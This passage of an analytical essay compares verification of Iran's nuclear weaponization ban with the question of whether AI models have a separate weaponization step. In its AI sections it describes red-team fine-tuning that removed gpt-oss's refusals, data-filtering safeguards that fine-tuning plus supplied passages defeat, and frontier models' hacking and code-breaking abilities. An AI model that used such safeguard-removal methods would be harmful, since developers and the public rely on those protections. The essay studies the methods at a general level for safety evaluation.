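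Verifying the ban would probably begin with a tip. An intelligence service might obtain a file or learn of a purchase. The agency could then question Iran, ask to interview the scientists and compare their answers with their publications. Hibbs and Persbo expected that detecting some violations would require intelligence.

Because inspectors would so often miss a hidden modeling group, finding nothing tells them little. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a country has a secret enrichment plant, and that their inspections would find 90 percent of such plants. If they find nothing, the odds fall to:

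1/9 × 0.10 = 1/90

That is a probability of about 1 percent. Now suppose they begin with the same odds that the country has a secret modeling group, but would find only 5 percent of such groups. After a search that finds nothing, the odds are:

1/9 × 0.95 = 0.95/9

The probability barely changes, ending at about 9.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a report that inspectors have seen no banned modeling should reassure us much less than a report that they have seen no banned enrichment.

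Section T did little to raise the chance of detection, but its ban on models could still be useful without routine inspections because it made the consequences of detection clearer. If a genuine document about a modeling project came to light, the project would violate the deal whether or not calculations count as "manufacture," and any of the other governments could start the process for restoring UN sanctions.

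### After the deal

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Under the deal's text, Iran could treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part." The US government acknowledged this, but in 2020 Britain, France and Germany did not accept that Iran was entitled to reduce its compliance. So even before the deal collapsed, its members disagreed about whether Section T still bound Iran.

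Iran reduced its compliance in steps from May 2019 and stopped implementing its commitments altogether on February 23, 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency says it last verified Section T that month and that Iran has not allowed verification since. The agency could therefore no longer check for the banned work, but this does not mean that Iran resumed it.

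In August 2025 the three European governments triggered the deal's "snapback" mechanism, and on September 27 the Security Council resolutions of 2006 to 2010 came back into effect. Iran, China and Russia reject the resolutions' return. In a letter of October 18, 2025, they argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the mechanism because they had stopped keeping their own commitments, and that the council's consideration of Iran's nuclear program had ended. Iran has declared the deal over, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as "effectively no longer in force."

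Section T had no end date, but this made no practical difference because the section depended on the rest of the deal. If the Europeans are right about snapback, Iran must again cooperate with the IAEA's investigation, which in principle gives the agency a stronger basis for asking about weapons work than Iran's safeguards agreement alone. But the restored resolutions do not replace Section T's list of banned activities. In June 2026 Iran told the agency that it had no obligations under those resolutions.

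Iran remains a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Article II still applies whichever side is right about snapback. A newly discovered computer model of a bomb would again raise the question of whether making it counted as "manufacture."

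## Intelligence judgements on whether weapons work stopped and restarted

Intelligence agencies have to decide what counts as a weapons program before they can say whether Iran has one, though they do not have to settle what the treaty forbids. In November 2007, the US agencies put their definition in a footnote to a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment.

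### The 2007 estimate and its footnote

Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, recounts how the agencies reached their judgment and reproduces the declassified text. In 2005 they had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and they reached essentially the same conclusion in a June 2007 draft. When new intelligence then arrived, the analysts worried that Iran might have planted it, so they checked it repeatedly against older information and added an annex on other ways to interpret it.

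In the final version of the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, U.S. intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until fall 2003, when Iran "halted its nuclear weapons program." They judged, also with high confidence, that the halt had lasted at least several years, but they had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program.

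The footnote defined the program as Iran's "nuclear weapon design and weaponization work" plus any covert uranium conversion or enrichment. It excluded conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared as civil, so a centrifuge at Natanz did not count as part of the weapons program, even though an identical one in a secret plant would have.

There is a good case for this definition. Brazil and Japan also enrich uranium, so a definition that included declared enrichment would not distinguish Iran from them. It would also have obscured the agencies' new finding, because Iran resumed declared enrichment in January 2006 while, in their view, weaponization remained halted. The drafters expected the text to stay classified and wrote for senior officials who already knew about the enrichment. They led with the halt because it was the biggest change from their earlier assessment.

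Critics objected that the definition left out the slowest and hardest part of getting a bomb. The Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* called it "extremely narrow" and criticized the agencies for treating the warhead as the main threat. Treverton thinks the agencies' analysis has held up well, but he accepts much of this objection. He describes weapon design as a well-understood engineering task and faults the published judgments for never explaining that the supply of fissile material would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. The agencies thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

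An example with invented numbers shows why the pace matters. Suppose that a country needs six years to produce fissile material and two years for weaponization, and that it can do both at once. It will have a weapon when it finishes the slower task, after six years. Now suppose it halts weaponization for the first four years:

4 + 2 = 6 years

The halt in weaponization has not delayed an Iranian bomb, but in 2007 it could still have been real and could have shown something about the government's intentions.

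President George W. Bush released the estimate's main judgments on December 3, 2007, partly because he expected them to leak. Most readers missed the footnote that excluded enrichment. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory," and Bush thought it had weakened support for new sanctions, even though the existing ones targeted that enrichment.

The agencies stood by their conclusion. In January 2012 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons and that the agencies did not know whether it would eventually decide to build them. Some analysts later used the nuclear archive to argue that the program had continued in disguise.

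### From "not undertaking" to "not building"

In later reports the agencies described Iran's activities without calling them a program. *Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Capability and Terrorism Monitoring Act of 2022* (2023), a report to Congress from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, stated that Iran was "not currently undertaking the key nuclear weapons-development activities" it would need for a testable device. The office had included such a sentence every year since 2019, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *U.S. Intelligence Assessment Drops Claim That Iran ‘Not Currently Undertaking’ Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

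The word "key" left some room, because scattered calculations or dual-use research might not qualify. But the sentence did address weaponization directly.

In July 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence dropped its earlier statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to develop a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, from USIP's Iran Primer, reproduces the new report, which states that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device" if it chose to. The year before, the office had written only of research that would bring Iran closer to producing fissile material. The new wording could cover weaponization but could equally describe enrichment, and the details that follow it concern uranium, centrifuges and missiles. A US official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agencies still did not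 believe Iran was building a weapon.

The change therefore withdrew a public assurance without announcing a restart. Albright and Burkhard (2024), in *We need a new discussion about Iran's nuclear weapons work*, thought the agencies were still understating the problem and accused them of "shielding" the Biden administration from having to act. Some of Bush's supporters had similarly suspected the 2007 analysts of political motives. Such suspicions may be reasonable, but they don't show what Iranian scientists were doing.

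By 2024 weaponization also mattered more to the timing. According to the July report, Iran could "quickly produce weapons-grade uranium" at several facilities. If the country in the example needs only one month to produce its fissile material, weaponization becomes the slower task, and a four-year halt delays the weapon by four years. The criticism of the 2007 footnote was strong when Iran had little enriched uranium, but much weaker once Iran had a large stock.

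In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the new director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon." She added that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei "has not authorized the nuclear weapons program he suspended in 2003," as quoted in *US Intelligence Says Iran Is ‘Not Building a Nuclear Weapon’*. Her statement rules out less than the 2023 sentence, though it sounds firmer. Physicists can model a device or test an initiator without building a weapon, and a small group might do so without Khamenei's authorization. The two statements are consistent, but Gabbard's does not restore the assurance that the agencies had dropped.

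### The war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that "if not stopped, Iran could produce a nuclear weapon in a very short time," as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Israel also claimed that Iran had made progress on weapon components.

Netanyahu's warning could have been based on the uranium stock alone, but the claim about components concerns weaponization and is hard to reconcile with Gabbard's testimony three months earlier. Israel may have had newer or better information. Outsiders could not check, and the US agencies, which also collect secret intelligence, had reached a different conclusion.

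Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor as IAEA director general, told CNN on June 17 that the agency did not have "any proof of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon." The headline of the article that quotes him, *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025), overstates this, because the agency could lack proof of a systematic effort and still have evidence of weapons work. In 2015 it had found that Iran modeled a nuclear device after 2003, but it did not consider that work part of a coordinated effort. In another June interview, quoted in Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*, Grossi said Iran had enough material for several warheads but he had no "tangible proof" of a program or plan to make one.

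So Grossi did not contradict Israel outright, and his agency had been unable to verify the deal's ban on weaponization work since 2021.

The United States joined the war and bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that all three were declared sites under IAEA safeguards. Under the 2007 definition, the declared work there was not part of a nuclear weapons program. The US government attacked the capacity to make fissile material, which critics of the footnote had considered most dangerous.

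In October 2025 Grossi went further than he had in June, telling Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that "there is no nuclear weapon program because we have been inspecting," and that doubts would grow if inspections did not continue. His warning about doubts is more convincing than his claim that there is no program, because the inspections had mainly covered nuclear material. Inspectors had also been shut out of the bombed sites for about four months by then.

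### Judgments since the war of February 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon warned in its new defense strategy that Iran's leaders had left open the possibility of seeking a nuclear weapon, according to the Washington Examiner. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. His death made part of the 2025 judgment obsolete, because that judgment depended on what he had personally authorized.

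Gabbard (2026) told the Senate Intelligence Committee in written testimony on March 18 that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made "no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability." AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) noted that this contradicted President Donald Trump's reasons for the new war, and that she did not repeat the claim aloud. She said instead that before the war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure," according to the official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). The agencies' annual threat assessment, ODNI (2026), gives a third version, in which Iran "was intending to try to recover."

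The three versions may all be true, because a government can intend to recover, or clear rubble and repair buildings, without yet rebuilding its centrifuge plants. But they give quite different impressions of how urgent the danger was, and none of them establishes whether weaponization had restarted.

Neither version of Gabbard's testimony repeated the statement that Iran was not building a weapon. In the written version, she said the agencies were watching for "early indicators" of whether Iran's current or future leaders would authorize a weapons program. This implies that the agencies knew of no such authorization, which is a weaker claim than that no weaponization work was going on.

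Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* reports that Israel still believes, as do some experts, that Iran secretly preserved key parts of the warhead effort it halted in 2003. The same article quotes Brewer, an analyst at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who thought Iran still had all its nuclear material and had probably stored it too deep for American bombs to reach.

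In November 2026 Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move toward a weapon. That is correct as far as public information goes, but the inspectors' absence also means that verification has been missing.

### Inspections and the stockpile in November 2026

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, its highest level, at 440.9 kilograms as of June 13, 2025. It based the estimate on Iran's own information, inspections up to June 12 and estimates of how the plants had been running. Grossi has warned that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and weaponized it. The IAEA does not know how much of the material survived the bombing.

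Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so they have missed about seventeen checks. Since June 2025 they have inspected only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. Grossi said on November 18 that the IAEA did not know where Iran's nuclear material was.

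Iran may have moved some of its nuclear equipment or materials. On the first day of the 2025 war, its foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials." Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility.

The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant holds nuclear material. Iran told the agency about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the war began that morning. The agency has described itself as increasingly concerned about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

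Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks. It also worries that information about its program might leak. On November 16 Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the requests for access might be an attempt to find out how well American weapons had worked.

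These concerns have some basis, since an attacker could use an inspector's report on the uranium to decide where to strike, and US officials have considered ground raids to seize it. A government would have good reason to hide its stock from people who want to bomb or capture it, whether it was building a weapon or had no plans for one. Iran's refusal is therefore weak evidence of weaponization, although it does prevent anyone from ruling weaponization out.

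Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was urgent, and he has called it Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that no technical obstacle remained (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). That answers a safety objection, but Iran's main objection is about being attacked.

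In the same week, Mohammad Javad Larijani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 percent for propulsion systems, though this was not an official decision. Some navies run reactors on such uranium, so propulsion would be another real use for a material that also suits weapons.

### What outsiders can still see

The agency now monitors Iran's nuclear sites through commercial satellite images and open sources. Intelligence services can also recruit informants and intercept messages. The table shows how well these methods can detect each of the main signs of weaponization.

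| Sign | Without inspectors | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building or clearing work at a suspect site | Usually visible from space | Images seldom show what the building is for |
| Dual-use purchases abroad | Sometimes visible to intelligence services | The buyer may have an ordinary use |
| Scientific papers | Visible | A weapons team would keep its important results secret |
| A decision to build a weapon | Only through informants or intercepted messages | The information may be false or planted |
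| Computer modeling | Almost invisible | It needs only an office |
| Component tests in a closed chamber | Almost invisible | Uranium traces require samples from the site |
| A full nuclear test | Visible to earthquake monitors | It comes after the weapon exists |

Most activity specific to weapons is hidden, while the signs that are easiest to see could usually point to either civilian or weapons work. The US agencies acknowledge in their 2026 assessment that dual-use technologies make it harder to detect work on weapons of mass destruction. The US government has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, which is a sensible way to look for work that satellites miss.

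Inspectors would not fill most of these gaps even if they returned, but they could count the uranium again. A government that decides to finish a weapon needs fissile material, and with monthly checks the agency could have noticed a large removal from the declared stock within weeks. That warning no longer exists for the 60 percent enriched uranium, so other governments may have to detect a restart from the weaponization work itself.

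US intelligence agencies' record of judging whether Iran's weapons work has stopped or restarted is not encouraging. They took about four years to conclude that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The National Intelligence Council, which produced the 2007 estimate, was not sure it would quickly detect a restart, even though inspectors were still visiting Natanz at the time.

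## Whether AI development has a separate weaponization step

Governments can look for an Iranian weapons effort because a bomb requires work that a nuclear power industry has no reason to do. It is less clear that making an AI system dangerous requires separate work of this kind.

AI companies mostly try to improve a model's general capability, or its broad ability in reasoning, coding and science. They or their customers can then specialize the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on narrower data or tasks. To find out whether AI has a separate weaponization step, we can ask how much dangerous ability this specialized work adds and whether anyone would do it for an innocent reason.

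If specialized work makes a general AI model much more dangerous and has no innocent use, it resembles building a neutron initiator, and inspectors would have something definite to look for. If it adds as much danger but has innocent uses, they would need evidence of purpose, as they did with Iran's detonators. If it adds little, the general model was already dangerous, and a search for specialized work would miss most of the danger.

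The amount added is easy to overstate, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose that a released model answers none of 100 dangerous questions because it refuses them all. Someone removes the refusals, and it answers 60. After further training on the dangerous subject, it answers 66. Compared with the released model, the gain is:

66 − 0 = 66

But the specialized training added only:

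66 − 60 = 6

The model could already have answered the other 60. These numbers are invented, but the problem came up in the most careful experiment of this kind.

### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and change. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

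They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser more effectively.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5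 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, a general skill. The biology-specific training seems to have contributed much less. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level.

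OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but outsiders can download the model and run the same test, so the result is easier to trust than most company tests. A more important limitation is that the researchers had only a modest amount of specialist data and did not repeat pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model picks up most of its factual knowledge. A government laboratory with unpublished data might gain more from fine-tuning than they did. They also did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become.

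### Leaving hazardous biology out

A developer could try to keep a model from learning hazardous biology during general training by removing the relevant text beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on versions without documents on dual-use biology.

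The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version, used in a later stage, had a second program check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

To measure the effect without handling real weapons information, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that someone with dangerous knowledge would tend to know. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on these questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing at random among the four options. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than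 chance on that version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards tend to fail within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid the main rival safeguard, but it did not have this effect on the filtered models.

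The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so an attacker with a search tool could get around part of the protection. No defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The study also tested only whether small models could recall facts, which is very different from planning or carrying out laboratory work.

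OpenAI had a less encouraging result. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without these cuts to its biology data. The two findings are compatible if a model can still learn a fact when half the documents containing it are removed, but not when all of them are.

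Iran needed a special project to acquire weapons knowledge, but an AI model can learn hazardous biology from ordinary training data unless its developer works to keep it out. A company may just not have bothered to filter its data, so the presence of such knowledge in its model is almost no evidence of the company's intentions.

Filtering could, however, create a weaponization step. Anyone who wanted to add hazardous biology knowledge to a filtered model would have to gather specialist text and train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data might be the main obstacle, since the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But vaccine researchers might want to add the same knowledge to a model, so even then the training would be dual-use.

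In biology, specialized training is a separate step but, on the 2025 evidence, a small one with innocent uses. The large and clearly weapons-specific steps still take place in the laboratory, where someone has to produce an agent and prepare it as a weapon, and neither study tested those steps.

### Where the Mythos models' hacking skill came from

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is in a small share of the documents. Hacking skill is harder to isolate because it draws on the same understanding of code that programmers use to write and repair software.

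OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggests that specialized training in hacking offered little benefit in 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security challenges from competitions in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither the fine-tuned model nor OpenAI's o3 succeeded at all without hints. The other training and sampling methods they tried added no more than four percentage points.

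The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, all general weaknesses that have little to do with security. If these were the main obstacle, a better general model should be much better at hacking without any special training.

Events in 2026 fit that prediction. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploited them. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account, these abilities came from general improvements in reasoning and understanding code, and Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's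 researchers call the model's skill at developing attacks a "step-change" and a main reason for limiting its release.

The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview. Two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, but Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers directed it to and gave it access. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that it could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. In May the institute tested a newer version on two simulated networks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate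 precisely (3 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent), but they show that the model can complete both networks.

These tests measure how good the model is but don't show how it got that way. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, suggests a rival explanation, that Mythos may have been the first model whose developer seriously used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Hacking suits this method well because a computer can check whether an attack has worked.

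The suspicion is reasonable, and OpenAI's failed attempt does not refute it. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so a model that rarely breaks into a network has little to learn from. A stronger model might improve quickly with the same training. Only Anthropic knows what it trained on, but a company might prefer to describe a dangerous skill as a side effect.

Some evidence for the general explanation comes from other companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. We would expect two companies to reach a similar level at about the same time if the skill follows from general progress, but also if both had started training on cyberattacks. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to publish a comparison of Mythos Preview before and after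 any security training, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

Whether the skill came from general improvement or from security training matters less for the question of weaponization. There was no specialized step if it came from general improvement, and even security training would be dual-use. Training a model to break into practice systems has a good innocent explanation, since a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for defense, through a program of more than $100 million to secure critical software.

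OpenAI's own classifications show how fast its general models improved. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level in cybersecurity. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

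For hacking, then, developing the model involves no separate weaponization step that an inspector could rely on finding. A step with a clearer purpose comes afterward, when someone directs the model at a particular network. Even that is innocent if the network's owner has agreed to a security test, but an investigator can check this by asking the owner.

### Code-breaking with a general model

Cryptography is a useful case because researchers deliberately directed general models at one problem. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other attack works on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems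 in use.

OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) later disclosed more serious findings in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

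*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken the internet's encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, turning a general model into a code-breaking tool is mainly a matter of deciding to spend computing power on it. The companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they also trained the models specially for this work.

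The US government treated the code-breaking work as something it could stop without stopping AI development. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had complied, and the joint statement mentions no pause. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work with AI, and a right for the agency to see significant findings first.

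The reported pause is the best evidence from any of these areas that a company can separate dangerous work from general development. Anthropic's managers evidently knew which projects to pause. But this is easier for a company that wants to cooperate, because its models keep improving at mathematics during the pause. A researcher could also ask a model about an abstract mathematical problem without mentioning the cipher that depends on it.

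Foreign companies do not have to pause at all. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources noted that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Taking two months as 60 days, the pause would have used up:

60/90 = 67 percent

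of the American lead in this kind of work, if Chinese companies were pursuing it too. It would not have reduced the lead in general capability, since that work continued.

Code-breaking research also has a strong innocent explanation. Users trust a cipher because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes this argument. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She favors care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research.

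How researchers handle a weakness is therefore better evidence of their purpose than their search for one. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they found to the government, which called on December 2 for a faster move to the newer encryption standards. A spy agency planning to read other people's messages would have kept quiet. But secrecy can also be well intentioned, because publishing an attack before users can change their systems would help criminals. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption on November 30, and independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. That same week, Anthropic withheld the details of the weaknesses in the older encryption.

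The NSA's request for a first look is ambiguous for the same reason. The agency helps protect American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and an early warning would help with both.

Cryptography, then, has a separate step, in which researchers direct a general model and a lot of computing power at a cipher. This step is dual-use, and its purpose becomes clearer only when the researchers decide whom to tell about the result.

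### The Pentagon dispute

The main dispute of 2026 over military use of AI was about an ordinary general model, even though military use is where a separate weaponization step would seem most likely. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 it was insisting on being able to use the companies' models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

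Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the second exception in a statement on February 26. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be important for national defense, but thought current models were not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and objected to a company setting conditions on military operations. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

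Neither side was arguing about whether Anthropic should build a special weapons model. The company already supplied national security agencies with versions of its models that refused less often when handling classified material, but these were still general models. An officer can ask the same model to summarize a maintenance manual or a list of possible targets. For this kind of desk work, the only specialized step may be giving the model access to secret files.

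The dispute therefore shows that a company cannot tell from a model's abilities alone whether its customer is using it for war. Anthropic tried to set limits on use through a contract, which works only if the customer accepts it and the company can detect violations. On a classified network, the company may see very little of how the model is used.

### Sensors, targets and authority to fire

An autonomous weapon needs much more than a general model. Its software has to recognize military objects in images from the weapon's sensors, run on hardware that fits in the weapon, and be connected so that it can trigger an attack.

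Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone video automatically, shows how much work recognition alone can take. Image recognition software was already widely available, but it had been trained mostly on ordinary photographs, so the project needed people to label large amounts of military footage. Google, which had helped with the software, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Their protest suggests that even staff at a company supplying general tools can regard integrating them into military systems as a distinct kind of work.

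The table sorts the main steps by whether they have another explanation.

| Integration step | Possible explanation other than attack | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling images of military vehicles | Reconnaissance or checking an arms control agreement | Dual-use |
| Connecting a model to live sensors | Navigation, border surveillance or rescue | Dual-use |
| Ranking objects as targets for a strike | Military exercises and war games | Close to weapons-specific |
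| Letting software trigger a weapon | None, apart from testing the weapon | Weapons-specific |

Without the last step, the software can only advise. That step also leaves evidence, such as hardware, test ranges, and written rules on who may authorize an attack, that a computer model of a nuclear device would not. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also calls for realistic testing and, for some systems, approval by senior officials before development begins.

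But finding this step does not show that a general AI model is involved. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A change of software or orders can also make a human-operated weapon autonomous, if its makers have already built the connection. An inspector who saw the hardware would then know that the weapon could fire by itself, but not whether anyone had allowed it to.

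Integrating an AI model into a weapon is a recognizable step, largely separate from building the model. Military planning and intelligence work involves hardly any such integration. Unlike Iran's alleged work on a nuclear device, weapons integration is done openly by many governments, so recognizing it as weapons-specific does not make it a violation.

### When testing resembles development

A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous has to try to make it do dangerous things. OpenAI's researchers, for example, trained a model to be as harmful as possible. An attacker with the same budget would have done similar work and produced a similar model.

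Iran's defensive explanation for the Physics Research Centre raised a similar problem, because preparing to defend against a nuclear attack also takes some knowledge of nuclear weapons. The safety explanation for OpenAI's experiment is much better supported. The researchers asked in advance whether the model would reach a defined level of danger, compared it with models that were already available, and used the answer in deciding whether to release it. They published the results, kept the detailed methods general, and did not release the altered model. Someone who only wanted a harmful model would have had little reason to make the comparisons.

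This evidence concerns the researchers' purpose and does not make the fine-tuned model safe. A thief who copied the model would have all of its abilities, whatever OpenAI had intended. The problem is worse with the cryptography findings, because the tests themselves produced dangerous knowledge. The companies responded by restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models.

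The strength of the safety argument for such tests depends on what defenders can do with the results. Goldwasser's case for attacking cryptography is strong because programmers can repair a software flaw once they know about it, and users can replace a weak cipher, although that may take years. The argument is weaker in biology, because learning that a model could help someone create a pathogen does not provide a vaccine. The result is still useful for deciding whether to release the model, but that decision may not require testers to find the limit of what the model can do.

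Testers can also avoid part of the problem by measuring something harmless that tends to accompany the dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their biology questions, and most of OpenAI's biology tests also used harmless substitutes. But a good score on a substitute may not mean that the model could help with a real weapon, just as an explosion with a substitute metal leaves some doubt about how uranium would behave.

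## Proposals to prohibit particular AI activities and how they could be checked

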